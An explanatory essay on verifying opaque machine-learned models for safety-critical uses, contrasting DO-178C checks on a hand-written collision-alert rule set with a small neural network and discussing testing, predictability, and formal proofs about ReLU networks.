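# Can opaque machine-learned systems be verified for safety-critical use?

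## How hand-written rules and trained models are checked

Safety-critical systems are machines whose failure can kill or injure people or cause other catastrophic harm. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies study by a committee of US experts, lists dozens of them, including flight controls, train brakes, ventilators and reactor shutdown systems. Some have very good safety records. In 2022, the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, or roughly one fatal accident in 25,000 years of daily flying. Traditionally, people have written the software in such systems rule by rule, and other people have checked each rule.

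A trained model's behaviour depends on numbers that a computer has fitted to data, sometimes millions of them, and nobody writes down the rules those numbers amount to. Neural networks are the best-known type. Engineers want them in aircraft, cars and hospitals because they can do tasks that hand-written code does badly, such as picking out a pedestrian in a camera image. They are called "black boxes" because people can see what goes in and what comes out, but cannot follow how one leads to the other.

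Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. Inspectors verify conventional software largely by following the logic from the requirements to the code. The argument against using opaque models in safety-critical systems is that a trained model has no human-written logic to follow, so nobody can verify it, and a system that nobody can verify should not be used where lives depend on it. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), a review of 217 papers, called the step from human-coded logic to learning "the quintessential reason why ML cannot currently comply" with safety measures. The review found no certification method for machine learning at the time, but it did not claim that none was possible. Aviation authorities have since begun to write some rules.

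The claim is partly right. The standard checks on aviation software do break down when applied to a neural network, each for a different reason. The reasons are easier to see in a task small enough for either hand-written rules or a trained model to handle.

### One alert, built twice

A cockpit device receives four numbers about another aircraft: the horizontal distance to it, the difference in height, and how fast each is shrinking. The device uses them to determine whether to sound a collision alert. Real collision-avoidance equipment is far more complex, and the thresholds and data in this example are invented.

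The first version is decision logic, a small tree with five branches. Its requirements are these:

1. Alert if the other aircraft is within 500 m horizontally and 100 m vertically.
2. Otherwise, stay silent if the distance is not shrinking.
3. Otherwise, stay silent if the aircraft are more than 40 seconds from meeting at their present closing speed.
4. Otherwise, alert if the height gap is under 200 m now or will be under 200 m when they meet.
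5. Otherwise, stay silent.

A programmer turns them into five lines:

```
if distance < 500 and gap < 100 then ALERT
elsif closing <= 0 then SILENT
elsif distance / closing > 40 then SILENT
elsif gap < 200 or gap - gap_closing * (distance / closing) < 200 then ALERT
else SILENT
```

For the second version, an engineer simulates 100,000 encounters between two aircraft and records the four numbers at some moment in each. She labels an example "alert" if the aircraft pass within 500 m horizontally and 100 m vertically of each other in the next 40 seconds, and "silent" otherwise. Fitting a model to labelled examples like these is called supervised learning.

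Her tiny network feeds four inputs into 16 units, those into another 16, and those into a single output unit. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and an offset, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. If the final score is above zero, the box sounds the alert. The weights and offsets, 369 numbers in all, start out random. A training program runs the examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, adjusts all 369 numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The engineer then freezes the numbers.

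Tambon and colleagues contrast deduction, where programmers write the rules, with induction, where the rules are learned from data. The network may be the better alert, since its labels record what the aircraft went on to do and the tree has only five rules of thumb. The question here is how anyone would check that.

### Checking the tree

Developers of airborne software normally follow DO-178C, a standard of December 2011 that both the American and the European aviation authorities accept. The more harm a failure could do, the more objectives they must meet. Level A, the most demanding, is for software whose failure could be catastrophic for the aircraft. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives the clearest account of the testing objectives. It covers the previous edition, DO-178B, but according to the *DO-178B/C Differences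 Tool* (2014), a guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration for its own engineers, the basic content on test coverage did not change.

The verifier starts with traceability. She links every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. For the tree this takes a minute, as there are five requirements and five lines. Tracing backward would catch a sixth line, left over from a flight test, that silences the alert at low altitude, because no requirement covers it. Under DO-178C this is "extraneous code", which the developer has to classify and deal with.

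Next, somebody other than the programmer reviews the code, mostly by reading it. A reviewer who has the requirements would notice a 45 where the 40 should be. She would also notice if the second and third lines were swapped, which would make the program divide by zero whenever the closing speed was zero.

Verifiers then write tests from the requirements, never from the code. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that someone who writes tests by looking at the code tends to assume that whatever it does is right, and cannot notice a requirement that the programmer forgot. Verifiers look at the code again only after running these tests, to measure how much of it the tests exercised, a measure engineers call structural coverage. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

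Levels A to C require statement coverage, which means that the tests have run every statement at least once. Levels A and B also require decision coverage, which means that every decision has come out both true and false. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means that the tests have shown that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

The fourth line of the tree shows what the last grade, MC/DC, adds. The line checks whether the gap is small now or will be small later. Suppose the aircraft are 150 m apart in height and separating in one test, and 600 m apart and level in another. The first test produces an alert and the second does not, so decision coverage is complete. But code that omitted the second condition would pass both tests, and the box would ignore an aircraft climbing into the other's path. MC/DC requires a third test,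 in which only the future gap is small.

Six tests are enough to give the whole tree full MC/DC:

| Distance (m) | Closing (m/s) | Height gap (m) | Gap closing (m/s) | Required | What it exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50 | 50 | 0 | Alert | Line 1, both conditions true |
| 400 | −10 | 150 | 0 | Silent | Line 1, height condition false; line 2 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 50 | 0 | Silent | Line 1, distance condition false; line 3 |
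| 3,000 | 150 | 150 | −5 | Alert | Line 4, small gap now |
| 3,000 | 150 | 600 | 25 | Alert | Line 4, small gap later |
| 3,000 | 150 | 600 | 0 | Silent | Line 4, both false; line 5 |

MC/DC is appealing because it generally needs a minimum of only *n* + 1 tests for *n* conditions, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of the logical expressions in five airborne units from 1995. The great majority had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. For 36 independent conditions, MC/DC generally needs a minimum of 37 tests, compared with about 69 billion for every combination.

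Coverage has limits even here. The six tests would miss both mistakes that the reader caught, the swapped lines and the 45 in place of the 40. The aircraft in the third row are 50 seconds apart, so the box stays silent with either number. The verifier needs further tests just either side of each threshold and at awkward values like zero, and DO-178C has separate provisions for normal-range and robustness tests. Coverage measures how thorough the tests were. It is useful here because one line of arithmetic handles every encounter on a branch of the tree, so a passed test on that branch is decent evidence about the other encounters.

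### The same checks on the network

The program that runs the network is about as short as the tree:

```
for each hidden layer
    for each unit in the layer
        total := offset + sum of (weight * input)
        if total < 0 then total := 0
score := offset + sum of (weight * last layer's totals)
if score > 0 then ALERT else SILENT
```

Requirement 3, the 40-second rule, cannot be traced to a specific part of the network. The code does not contain it and would be the same for a network that sorted photographs. No weight holds the number 40 either. The network's response to time to meeting depends on all 369 numbers together, and changing one of them shifts the score for a large share of all encounters. Tracing backward from a weight to a requirement also fails. For example, no requirement accounts for the 212th weight, which is −0.37.

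The weights seem to fit a category in DO-178C called a parameter data item, a set of values that the program reads from a file and that alters its behaviour without any change to the code. According to the FAA's summary, the requirements should describe how the software uses the data, how the data are structured and, when applicable, what value each element has, and the developer must verify that the file is correct and complete. An engineer can explain where each value in an ordinary table of limits for a particular aircraft came from, but with the network she can check only that the file in the aircraft matches the file that training produced. That check is useful, but it doesn't show whether a particular weight, such as −0.37, is a good value.

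A reviewer can also find mistakes in the hand-written loop by reading it, but a trained model's weights contain no readable rules to check.

Coverage fails as a check on the network because the network passes too easily. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out that every input exercises all the neurons of a network to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. The alert network needs two, because the "if" in its last line must come out both true and false. The other "if" runs 32 times on every input, once per unit, and will almost certainly come out both ways on the first run. Since each decision has only one condition, the same two tests also achieve MC/DC. Two encounters therefore meet the level A coverage criterion for a program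 with 369 unexplained numbers in it, while the five readable lines needed six.

What has gone wrong is that coverage counts lines and branches of code, and the network's behaviour is in the numbers. One could try to force the network back into the shape of a tree. Each unit either passes its total on or outputs zero, and once it is settled which of the 32 units do which, the whole network collapses into one plain linear formula in the four inputs. The network is therefore equivalent to a branching program with one formula per pattern. How many branches? The first 16 units can divide the space of possible inputs into at most 1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820 = 2,517 regions, and the next 16 can divide each of those up to 2,517 ways again, for a ceiling of about 6.3 million. A trained network of this size would probably use a small fraction of them. But even a few thousand formulas are too many for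 a person to review, and none of them would come with a requirement attached. (The same structure is what lets mathematicians prove certain properties of small networks.)

This also weakens the evidence from each test. A passed test on the tree supports a conclusion about a whole branch, and the verifier can see exactly where that branch ends. With the network, she has no such boundary to inspect, so she has to assume that encounters close to the one she tested get similar answers. The National Academies raise the same difficulty for learned components in general, noting that the data serve as the specification but cannot cover every combination of inputs, so safety depends on assuming smoothness between the examples.

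Some of the conventional process survives. The loop is ordinary software, so DO-178C works on it. The six encounters in the table also work as tests of the network, because the requirements covered only what the box should do. The collision alert is an easier case in this respect than a network that looks at camera images, where the National Academies note that it is unclear how anyone would specify that there is a car in the picture. The verifier of such a network loses the requirement itself, which is a more serious loss than the trace.

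### Training, validation and test sets

People who build trained models rely on a different kind of evidence, from splitting their data. The engineer might put 70,000 of her 100,000 encounters in a training set, 15,000 in a validation set and 15,000 in a test set. The training program uses only the training set. She uses the validation set to choose between versions of the model, for example to decide whether 16 units per layer work better than 8 or whether training has gone on too long. She runs the model on the test set only once, after every choice is final.

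Training accuracy, the share of correct answers on the training set, is almost useless as evidence of how a system will perform on new encounters. A program that simply stored all 70,000 examples and looked up the answers would score 100% but have no way to answer the 70,001st. A network with enough weights can come close to doing the same. Held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples kept out of training, is better evidence. If the network scores 99.6% on the training set and 97.2% on the test set, 97.2% is the figure to quote, and the gap roughly indicates how much the network has memorised. Validation accuracy is better evidence than training accuracy but weaker than test accuracy. It is slightly too high for the chosen version because the engineer picked the version that did best on the validation set. Test accuracy becomes inflated in the same way if she adjusts the network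 after seeing the result and runs the test again.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by a working group drawn mainly from French aerospace, rail and car companies, distinguishes three sources of the error that remains after training. The chosen family of functions may not contain the right one, since 32 units can produce only a limited range of shapes. The training set is only a sample of the encounters that could occur. The fitting procedure may also stop at parameter values that are not the best available. Held-out accuracy measures the total error but not how much each source contributes.

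Hayhurst and colleagues wrote in 2001 that statistical approaches to quality assurance work well for physical devices but do not apply to software, and gave this as one reason the industry relies on structural coverage. For a trained model, however, structural coverage is uninformative, and statistical testing provides most of the available evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how many tests there are and where they come from.

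### Verification against validation

Engineers also use "validation" to mean checking whether the requirements, and the system built to them, suit the intended use. This meaning is unrelated to the 15,000 encounters. It also differs from verification, which means checking whether the system meets its requirements.

The tree has a flaw that can be found only by asking the second question. Two aircraft fly almost parallel at the same height, 600 m apart and closing at 10 m/s. They are 60 seconds from meeting, so under requirement 3 the box gives no alert. Then one turns towards the other, the closing speed jumps to 100 m/s, and the alert sounds with six seconds left. Every trace, review and test would pass, because the code correctly implements a requirement that is itself wrong.

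For the network, the same question applies to the data. If the engineer had labeled her simulated encounters by running the tree on them, the network would learn the tree's flaw, and a test set labeled the same way would count the resulting errors as correct. Labels based on what the aircraft did next are better, but only if the simulation includes pilots who turn suddenly. Tambon and colleagues point out that an algorithm can work as its developers trained it to but not as they intended, so they want the concept of specification to include the data and the learning process as well as the code. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a draft aviation standard for machine learning that similarly separates validation of the learned component's requirements from verification of the data sets and trained model against those requirements.

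### What "opaque" covers

People use "opaque" in at least three senses, which the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). Some systems are opaque because their owners keep them secret. Others are opaque to most people because reading code is a specialist skill. A third kind of opacity comes from the scale and complexity of machine learning, and it remains even when the weights are public and an expert examines them.

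These kinds of opacity have different remedies. If a manufacturer refuses to release the five lines of the tree, the tree is a black box to the airline that buys it, but a contract or a regulator can require their release. A pilot who does not read code can ask someone who does. Neither remedy helps with the 369 numbers. A certifier normally has both access and expertise, so only Burrell's third kind of opacity can support the argument that trained models are beyond verification.

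Not every trained model is opaque. Decision trees are a standard technique of supervised learning, and the engineer could have fitted one to her 100,000 encounters with a limit of five branches. The result would have been very like the hand-written version, with perhaps 37.2 seconds where the programmer put 40. Anyone could read it, and MC/DC would be as meaningful for it as for the original. A weaker form of the traceability problem would remain, since the only reason anyone could give for 37.2 is that it fitted best. In their table of techniques, Delseny and colleagues also describe trees as unstable, so a slightly different set of encounters might have produced a different tree. Engineers commonly combine hundreds of learned trees into one model to gain accuracy, but this quickly makes the model hard to read.

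A program written by people can still be hard to understand. Hayhurst and colleagues quote an earlier writer's remark that any non-trivial program almost always acquires structure that cannot be worked out from its top-level specification. The standard includes structural coverage largely because reading and requirements-based testing were not expected to find everything in the code. A million-line control program that contains decisions with 36 conditions, and most of whose programmers have retired, may be as hard for any one person to follow as a small neural network.

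The verifier has options with the old program that she lacks with the network. She can check it one module at a time, and most modules have a name and some stated purpose. When a module makes no sense, she can have someone document what it does as a new requirement, split it up, or rewrite it, and then trace and test the result like any other code. With the network, she can ask for retraining, but that will produce 369 different numbers that are no better explained than the first set.

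## Does opacity mean unpredictability?

People who object to opaque models often treat opacity and unpredictability as the same problem. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) comes close to doing so in one passage of *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The ICRC observes that users often cannot know how a machine learning system reaches its output, and then calls the same algorithms unpredictable. Much of the writing on this question concerns weapons, because a commander who cannot foresee an attack's effects will struggle to keep it lawful.

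"Unpredictable" can mean at least four things:

- The system may give different outputs for the same input.
- Nobody can tell what the output for a given input will be without running the system.
- Nobody knows how often the system is wrong.
- Nobody knows what situations the system will meet.

A system can have any of these problems without the others, and most of them have little to do with whether anyone can understand its internal workings.

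### Same input, different output

The frozen collision network contains nothing random, so the same four numbers fed to the same box produce the same score every time. The training program picked the starting weights at random, but it did so before anyone installed the box.

In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) describe trained models as probabilistic functions. They mean that training fits a model to give the most likely answer in light of its examples, not that the finished model picks its answers at random. A network that is wrong about 2.8% of encounters is wrong about the same ones every time, so a second copy of the network would be useless as a cross-check.

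Language models are different, because the companies that run them add randomness on purpose. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the randomness ought to disappear.

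Opacity does not mean unpredictability. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* pointed out that commercial language-model services still don't give repeatable answers at temperature zero. The underlying problem is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it at 1.00 again. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

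The services process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, which slightly changes the score for each word. When two words are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen, and that choice affects every later word. A popular explanation was that the chips do many additions at once and finish them in an unpredictable order, but the software developer Simon Willison, quoting the post, reports that the laboratory rejected this as the main cause.

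Engineers can remove this variation, but the model then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines published code that makes the arithmetic independent of batch size, and used it to run a small open model, Qwen3-8B, repeatably. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same fix in SGLang, a program for running language models. The average slowdown was 34.35%, compared with 61.5% in Thinking Machines' post. SGLang also lets the user set a "seed", the starting number for the random draw, so that the same request can produce the same text even at a higher temperature. The whole input must be the same, though. If a user asks a chatbot the same question twice in one conversation, the second input is different because it includes the first exchange.

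None of this follows from opacity. A programmer could add a line to the five-line tree that makes it stay silent whenever a random number is below 0.01, and the tree would be as readable as before. Designers may have reasons to add randomness. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, a legal study of opaque AI in weapons, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) mention randomisation as a way to stop an enemy from learning how to game a system, and they count it as a further source of unpredictability.

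A system that keeps learning in use is harder to predict because its weights change with experience. An encounter that set off the alert last week may not do so today, and even with the same random seed, nobody can restore last week's version unless someone saved it. Stadelmann and colleagues say that the vast majority of deployed models have fixed parameters, and that they know of no widely used language model that learns continually. But when a manufacturer retrains a model and sends out an update, the operator sees similar changes in larger steps.

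### Readable but unpredictable, opaque but predictable

Nobody can tell by looking at the 369 weights whether the box will sound for a particular encounter. The only way to find out is to run the network. A fully readable program can also be impossible to predict without running it, so this property isn't unique to opaque systems.

A system can be transparent and still hard to predict. SHA-256 is a cryptographic hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a 64-character string that serves as its fingerprint. The US government has published every step, and even the constants, unlike the weights in a neural network, have a stated origin, since they come from the square and cube roots of small prime numbers. A verifier could trace, review and test a SHA-256 program by conventional methods. But "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3, and nobody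 knows a quicker way to predict the string for a new text than to carry out the steps. The designers intended this, because a predictable fingerprint would be easy to forge.

So readable rules alone do not make a program's outputs predictable. The collision tree is predictable because its rules are also simple enough for a pilot to follow in her head.

A drug's effects can be predictable even when its mechanism is unknown. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Researchers can still measure how often such drugs help and what harm they do by testing them on many people. Some defenders of black-box models in medicine argue from this comparison that a model with well-tested accuracy does not need an explanation, and that requiring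 one could deprive patients of a more accurate diagnosis.

The history of medicine also shows that a good explanation can mislead. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because they thought this would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it did not. Researchers in the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial gave vitamin supplements to people at high risk of lung cancer to try to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were getting more cancer, and dying more often, than those who were not.

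The comparison with lithium is imperfect because held-out accuracy measures only how often a model's outputs match the labels. A drug trial measures the drug's effect on people by comparing patients who take it with patients who don't. A collision alert could match its labels 97.2% of the time and still not help, for example if it usually sounded too late for the pilot to act. Comparable evidence for the network would require a trial of crews flying with and without it.

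Still, the comparison shows that a system's error rate can be measured without explaining its errors. Stadelmann and colleagues call machine learning an empirical science because no theory tells a developer in advance how accurate a model will be. She has to measure its accuracy on held-out examples and assume that later cases will resemble them. The same is true of the tree. Its five lines show exactly when it will sound, but someone would have to run it on thousands of encounters to learn how many of its alerts are false.

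*Predictable AI* is a small research programme focused on this kind of statistical prediction. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable outcomes of AI systems, such as performance and safety. By that definition, an opaque model can be highly predictable.

### Errors that look senseless

An error rate would be easier to accept if the errors looked reasonable. People expect a tired radiologist to miss a faint shadow, but not one the size of a fist. Trained models sometimes make mistakes that glaring, and these mistakes do much to make the models seem erratic.

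Stadelmann and colleagues argue that the method should be expected to produce such errors. In their example, a language model was told that a surgeon, who is the boy's father, says he cannot operate because the boy is his son, and was asked who the surgeon is to the boy. The model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. The question states the answer, but it closely resembles a riddle, widely shared online, in which the surgeon is the mother. A model that has learned which answers usually follow which questions will tend to give the riddle's answer.

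They also explain why errors cluster. Their toy example fits a curve through eleven data points. The curve stays near the truth where the points are close together, but it can be far off in a wide gap between two points, where no data constrain it. The model still returns a number for any input in the gap, with no sign that the number may be wrong. In the collision example, the network would be least reliable for kinds of encounter that the simulator rarely produced.

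The argument is useful, but it lets us predict less than the word "predictable" suggests. It gives an engineer reason to be suspicious of questions that look like famous ones, and of regions with little data. She could not have used it to predict that the model would fail this riddle, since other models might well answer it correctly. It is also much easier to explain an error afterwards than to list errors in advance.

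### Situations nobody can foresee

The same ICRC report distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how it will perform in a particular circumstance. It also distinguishes knowing how a system works from knowing the outcome of using it. The example is an anti-personnel landmine. A mine can be extremely reliable, and everyone knows that it explodes when something heavy enough presses on it, but the person who lays it does not know who will step on it or when. Landmines contain no machine learning, yet their consequences are so hard to foresee that most countries have banned them.

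Arthur Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), similarly distinguished technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability concerns how consistently a system performs its task, while operational predictability concerns whether its users can anticipate what it will do. His example is a drone that maps a network of tunnels on its own. The drone may be technically predictable and exceptionally reliable, but its users cannot know exactly which actions it will take because they do not know what is in the tunnels. He concluded that all autonomous systems have some operational unpredictability by design, since they are meant for situations that their users cannot anticipate.

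In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) accepts that people may not know what an opaque system will do, but doubts that this is a special problem. A commander who sends soldiers into tunnels does not know what they will do either, and no one knows what even a perfectly transparent computer program will do without knowing its input. Wood says the important thing is whether people can predict what the system will do given various inputs. He compares opaque systems to animals in combat roles. A handler who has trained with a dog can often predict its behavior without knowing anything about its brain.

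Wood is right that unknown tunnels are not the drone's fault, but "given various inputs" overlooks a difference between the two collision alerts. A pilot who knows the tree can predict its output for a whole range of inputs at once. For example, it gives no alert for any aircraft more than 500 m away and more than 40 seconds from meeting. An engineer can find the network's exact output for any single case by typing in four numbers, but she has no rule that covers the whole range. With a camera system, even a single case is hard to check, because millions of different images fit the description "a pedestrian at dusk". She can only collect some of them and report that the network found the pedestrian in, say, 962 out of 1,000.

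The drawback of opacity is that we have a percentage for each type of situation instead of a rule, and the percentage is only as reliable as the sample used to estimate it.

Kwik and Van Engers add a practical reason why opacity and unpredictability tend to occur together. Armed forces turn to opaque models for complicated tasks in changing, crowded environments, because nobody can write adequate rules for those tasks. Someone choosing between a hand-written program and a neural network is therefore often also choosing between a simple setting and a messy one. The association is real, but it comes from what people use the models for.

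Wood also discusses Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), who, in his account, argue that machine learning makes weapons inherently unpredictable. He notes that they define autonomous weapons stringently and that their objection is aimed at systems that keep learning in the field. The objection is a serious one for those systems, because every change to the weights produces a system that nobody has tested, and the enemy has some influence over what the system learns. Even there, "inherently" seems too strong, since the designers could limit how far the weights may move or hold back each new version until it passes the tests again. Wood cites two legal scholars, McFarland and Assaad, who conclude that learning in use calls for much stricter review but does not make a weapon unpredictable by default.

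Nearly all systems in service use frozen networks, whose weights do not change during use. Calling these networks inherently unpredictable amounts to saying that they will encounter things that were not in their training data. That is true, but landmines also encounter things their designers did not anticipate.

| | Network with fixed weights | Language model that samples its words | System that learns in use |
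|---|---|---|---|
| Can the same input give different outputs? | No, on the same hardware and software | Yes, unless engineers fix the seed and the arithmetic | Yes, as the weights change |
| Can anyone foretell an output without running it? | Rarely | Rarely, and one run does not settle the next | Rarely, and a run on last week's version proves little |
| Can testers measure the error rate? | Yes, for conditions like those of the test | Yes, if they ask each question many times | Only for the version they tested |
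| Do users know what it will meet? | Depends on where they use it | Depends on where they use it | Depends on where they use it |

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, raised a harder problem in *AI, the Box, and the Black*, a June 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre. He asked whether good test results can justify using a system whose method is unknown. Nobody can rule out that the system reached its right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same logic may later produce a disastrously wrong answer.

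The collision alert shows how this could happen. Suppose a flaw in the simulator makes the other aircraft climb or descend on every collision course it generates. The network may then learn that an aircraft in level flight is harmless. It would still score 97.2% on the test set, because the test encounters come from the same simulator and the false rule works on them too. A larger test set from that simulator would not reveal the error. If two real aircraft then approached head-on at the same height, the alert would not sound.

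Researchers have caught real models relying on false cues of this kind. But a wrong reason does harm only when it leads to a wrong answer. If the test encounters are a fair sample of those the box will meet, the measured error rate holds whatever the network's reasons are, because any bad reasoning that matters there has already shown up as errors. Boothby's objection shows that passing the tests doesn't establish that the box will work elsewhere. It also applies to rare situations that the tests were too small to include.

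Hand-written rules are open to the same objection. The tree's 40-second rule is right for most encounters but fails in the near-parallel one, even though the rule is readable. However, errors in hand-written rules are more likely to be found before use. If a programmer had written "stay silent if the other aircraft is level", a reviewer would have seen the line and removed it. With the network, someone has to think of testing level flight to find the error.

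In this case, the network would fail the first of the six tests written for the tree, which has an aircraft 400 m away in level flight with a height gap of 50 m. That test works because its author started from the requirements instead of drawing encounters from the simulator. Testers can also list the wrong cues a model might have learned to rely on, and build cases in which each one would give the wrong answer. They will only catch the cues they think of, and a camera network has far more possible cues than a network with four inputs.

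Boothby also considers the reply that people make mistakes. He thinks the difference is that investigators can usually identify and understand a human error and learn from it, whereas with an AI system they may not find out what went wrong in time, or at all. He is partly right. If the box recorded its inputs, engineers could replay the fatal encounter exactly and try thousands of small variations on it, which no accident investigator can do with a pilot. But the replay would not show them a faulty line of code to correct, and if they retrained the network on level encounters, they would have to test the new network from the beginning.

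He does not conclude that opaque systems are unusable. He expects governments to treat trust as a matter of degree and to demand more of it where a failure would be worse. He suggests they might need a trust level of ten out of ten for a decision to use nuclear weapons.

### What an error rate leaves out

Suppose that none of these problems applies and the 97.2% is correct. The network then made 420 mistakes in 15,000 test encounters. Suppose also that 500 of those encounters involved an aircraft that turned sharply just after the box took its reading, and that 400 of the mistakes were among them. The network was then wrong in 80% of the sharp turns and in about 0.14% of the other encounters. The 97.2% is correct for the whole set, but it greatly overstates the network's accuracy for a pilot whose neighbour is about to turn and slightly understates it for everyone else.

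The engineer can report the turns separately if she thinks to look for them. Someone may then ask about turns at night or turns by helicopters, and each smaller group has fewer test cases behind its percentage. Dividing the cases far enough leaves a single encounter, which the box gets either right or wrong. The overall rate would also be the same whether all 420 mistakes were false alarms or all were missed collisions.

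The error rate for a single decision also doesn't translate directly into the error rate for a longer task. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a model that inspects manufactured items using up to 30 images of each, and classifies 95% of the images correctly. The chance that it gets all 30 right is 0.95^30, or about 21.5%, so it makes at least one mistake on 78.5% of the items. That calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If bad lighting made the model wrong about all the images of an item at once, the share of items with a mistake could be as low as 5%. The accuracy per image is the same in both cases, so the factory cannot use it alone to predict how many items will have mistakes.

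UNIDIR's researchers describe the resulting position as one of "known unknowns". When UNIDIR released Holland Michel's 2021 report on the subject, he called the ways autonomous systems fail "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, point out that it may be impossible to blame anyone for a particular failure that nobody could have anticipated, even though everyone could have anticipated some harm because such systems are known to fail.

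Engineers can come closer to predicting whether a single answer is right by having the model attach a confidence to each one. If they calibrate it well, the model will be right about nine times out of ten when it gives a confidence of 90%. Stadelmann and colleagues list several ways of estimating confidence, but warn that many need extra computing power and expertise, and that commercial systems often don't include them. They also warn that a model can still be confident and wrong. Even with perfect calibration, one in ten answers given with 90% confidence is wrong, and the pilot can't tell from the number whether hers is one of them.

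## Mathematical proofs about trained networks

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set. It requires the program's exact workings, which a trained network's file contains in full. A reviewer cannot interpret the 369 numbers in the collision network, but a computer can do algebra with them even if no one knows why the 212th weight is −0.37.

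Requirement 1 of the collision alert is that the box must sound if the other aircraft is within 500 m horizontally and 100 m vertically. Nobody can say which weights carry this out, but a prover, a program that does such proofs, can search for an exception: an encounter inside those limits, at any speed the aircraft can fly, for which the network stays silent. If the prover shows that there is no exception, the network meets requirement 1 for every such encounter, which no number of tests could establish. If there is an exception, the prover can print it. The search would find the flaw in the imaginary network that had learned to treat level aircraft as harmless, even if nobody had thought of testing level flight.

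### A proof by hand

Engineers call the step in which a unit passes on its total, or zero if the total is negative, a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A network with two of them is small enough to work through on paper. Its inputs, x1 and x2, both lie between 0 and 1, and its output is

ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

Suppose the output must never be negative. The input (1, 0) gives 0, (0.5, 0.5) gives 1, and (0.2, 0.9) gives 1.1. These three tests pass, but infinitely many other inputs remain untested.

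The proof method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the ReLU turns it into something between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2. The range of −1 to 2 contains every possible output, but it doesn't settle the question because no input can produce −1. That bound combines the smallest first term, which needs both inputs to be 0, with the largest second term, which needs x1 to be 1.

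Splitting into cases solves the problem. If x1 is at least as large as x2, the second ReLU outputs x1 − x2, and the network's output is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2. If x1 is smaller than x2, the second ReLU outputs zero, and the network's output is x1 + x2. Neither input can be negative, so the output can't be negative in either case, which completes the proof. The first ReLU needed no split because the ranges had already shown that its total is never negative.

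Two other methods give tighter bounds but don't prove that the output is never negative. One replaces the ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so the output is at least x1 + x2 − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, which is never less than −0.5. That is better than −1, though still not enough. The other method cuts the square of possible inputs into small tiles and applies interval arithmetic to each. With ten tiles along each side, it proves that the output is at least −0.1, and with a thousand, at least −0.001. The bound never reaches zero, but −0.001 may be close enough for some engineers. Modern tools combine all of these methods, using quick bounds where they suffice and splitting where they don't. Computing bounds from ranges and lines in this way is called bound propagation.

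*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) calls bounding methods incomplete when used alone. Their proofs are correct, but they may fail to prove a property that holds, as interval arithmetic did here. Complete methods always give a definite answer eventually, but they scale badly.

### Why the cases multiply

One uncertain ReLU gave two cases. Each additional one doubles the number, so *n* uncertain ReLUs give 2ⁿ cases. The collision network's 32 units have about 4.3 billion on-off patterns, and a network with 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of these patterns never occur for any input, but the prover still has to rule them out.

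The difficulty comes entirely from the ReLUs. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the rest of a network is a set of linear equations, which standard software handles easily.

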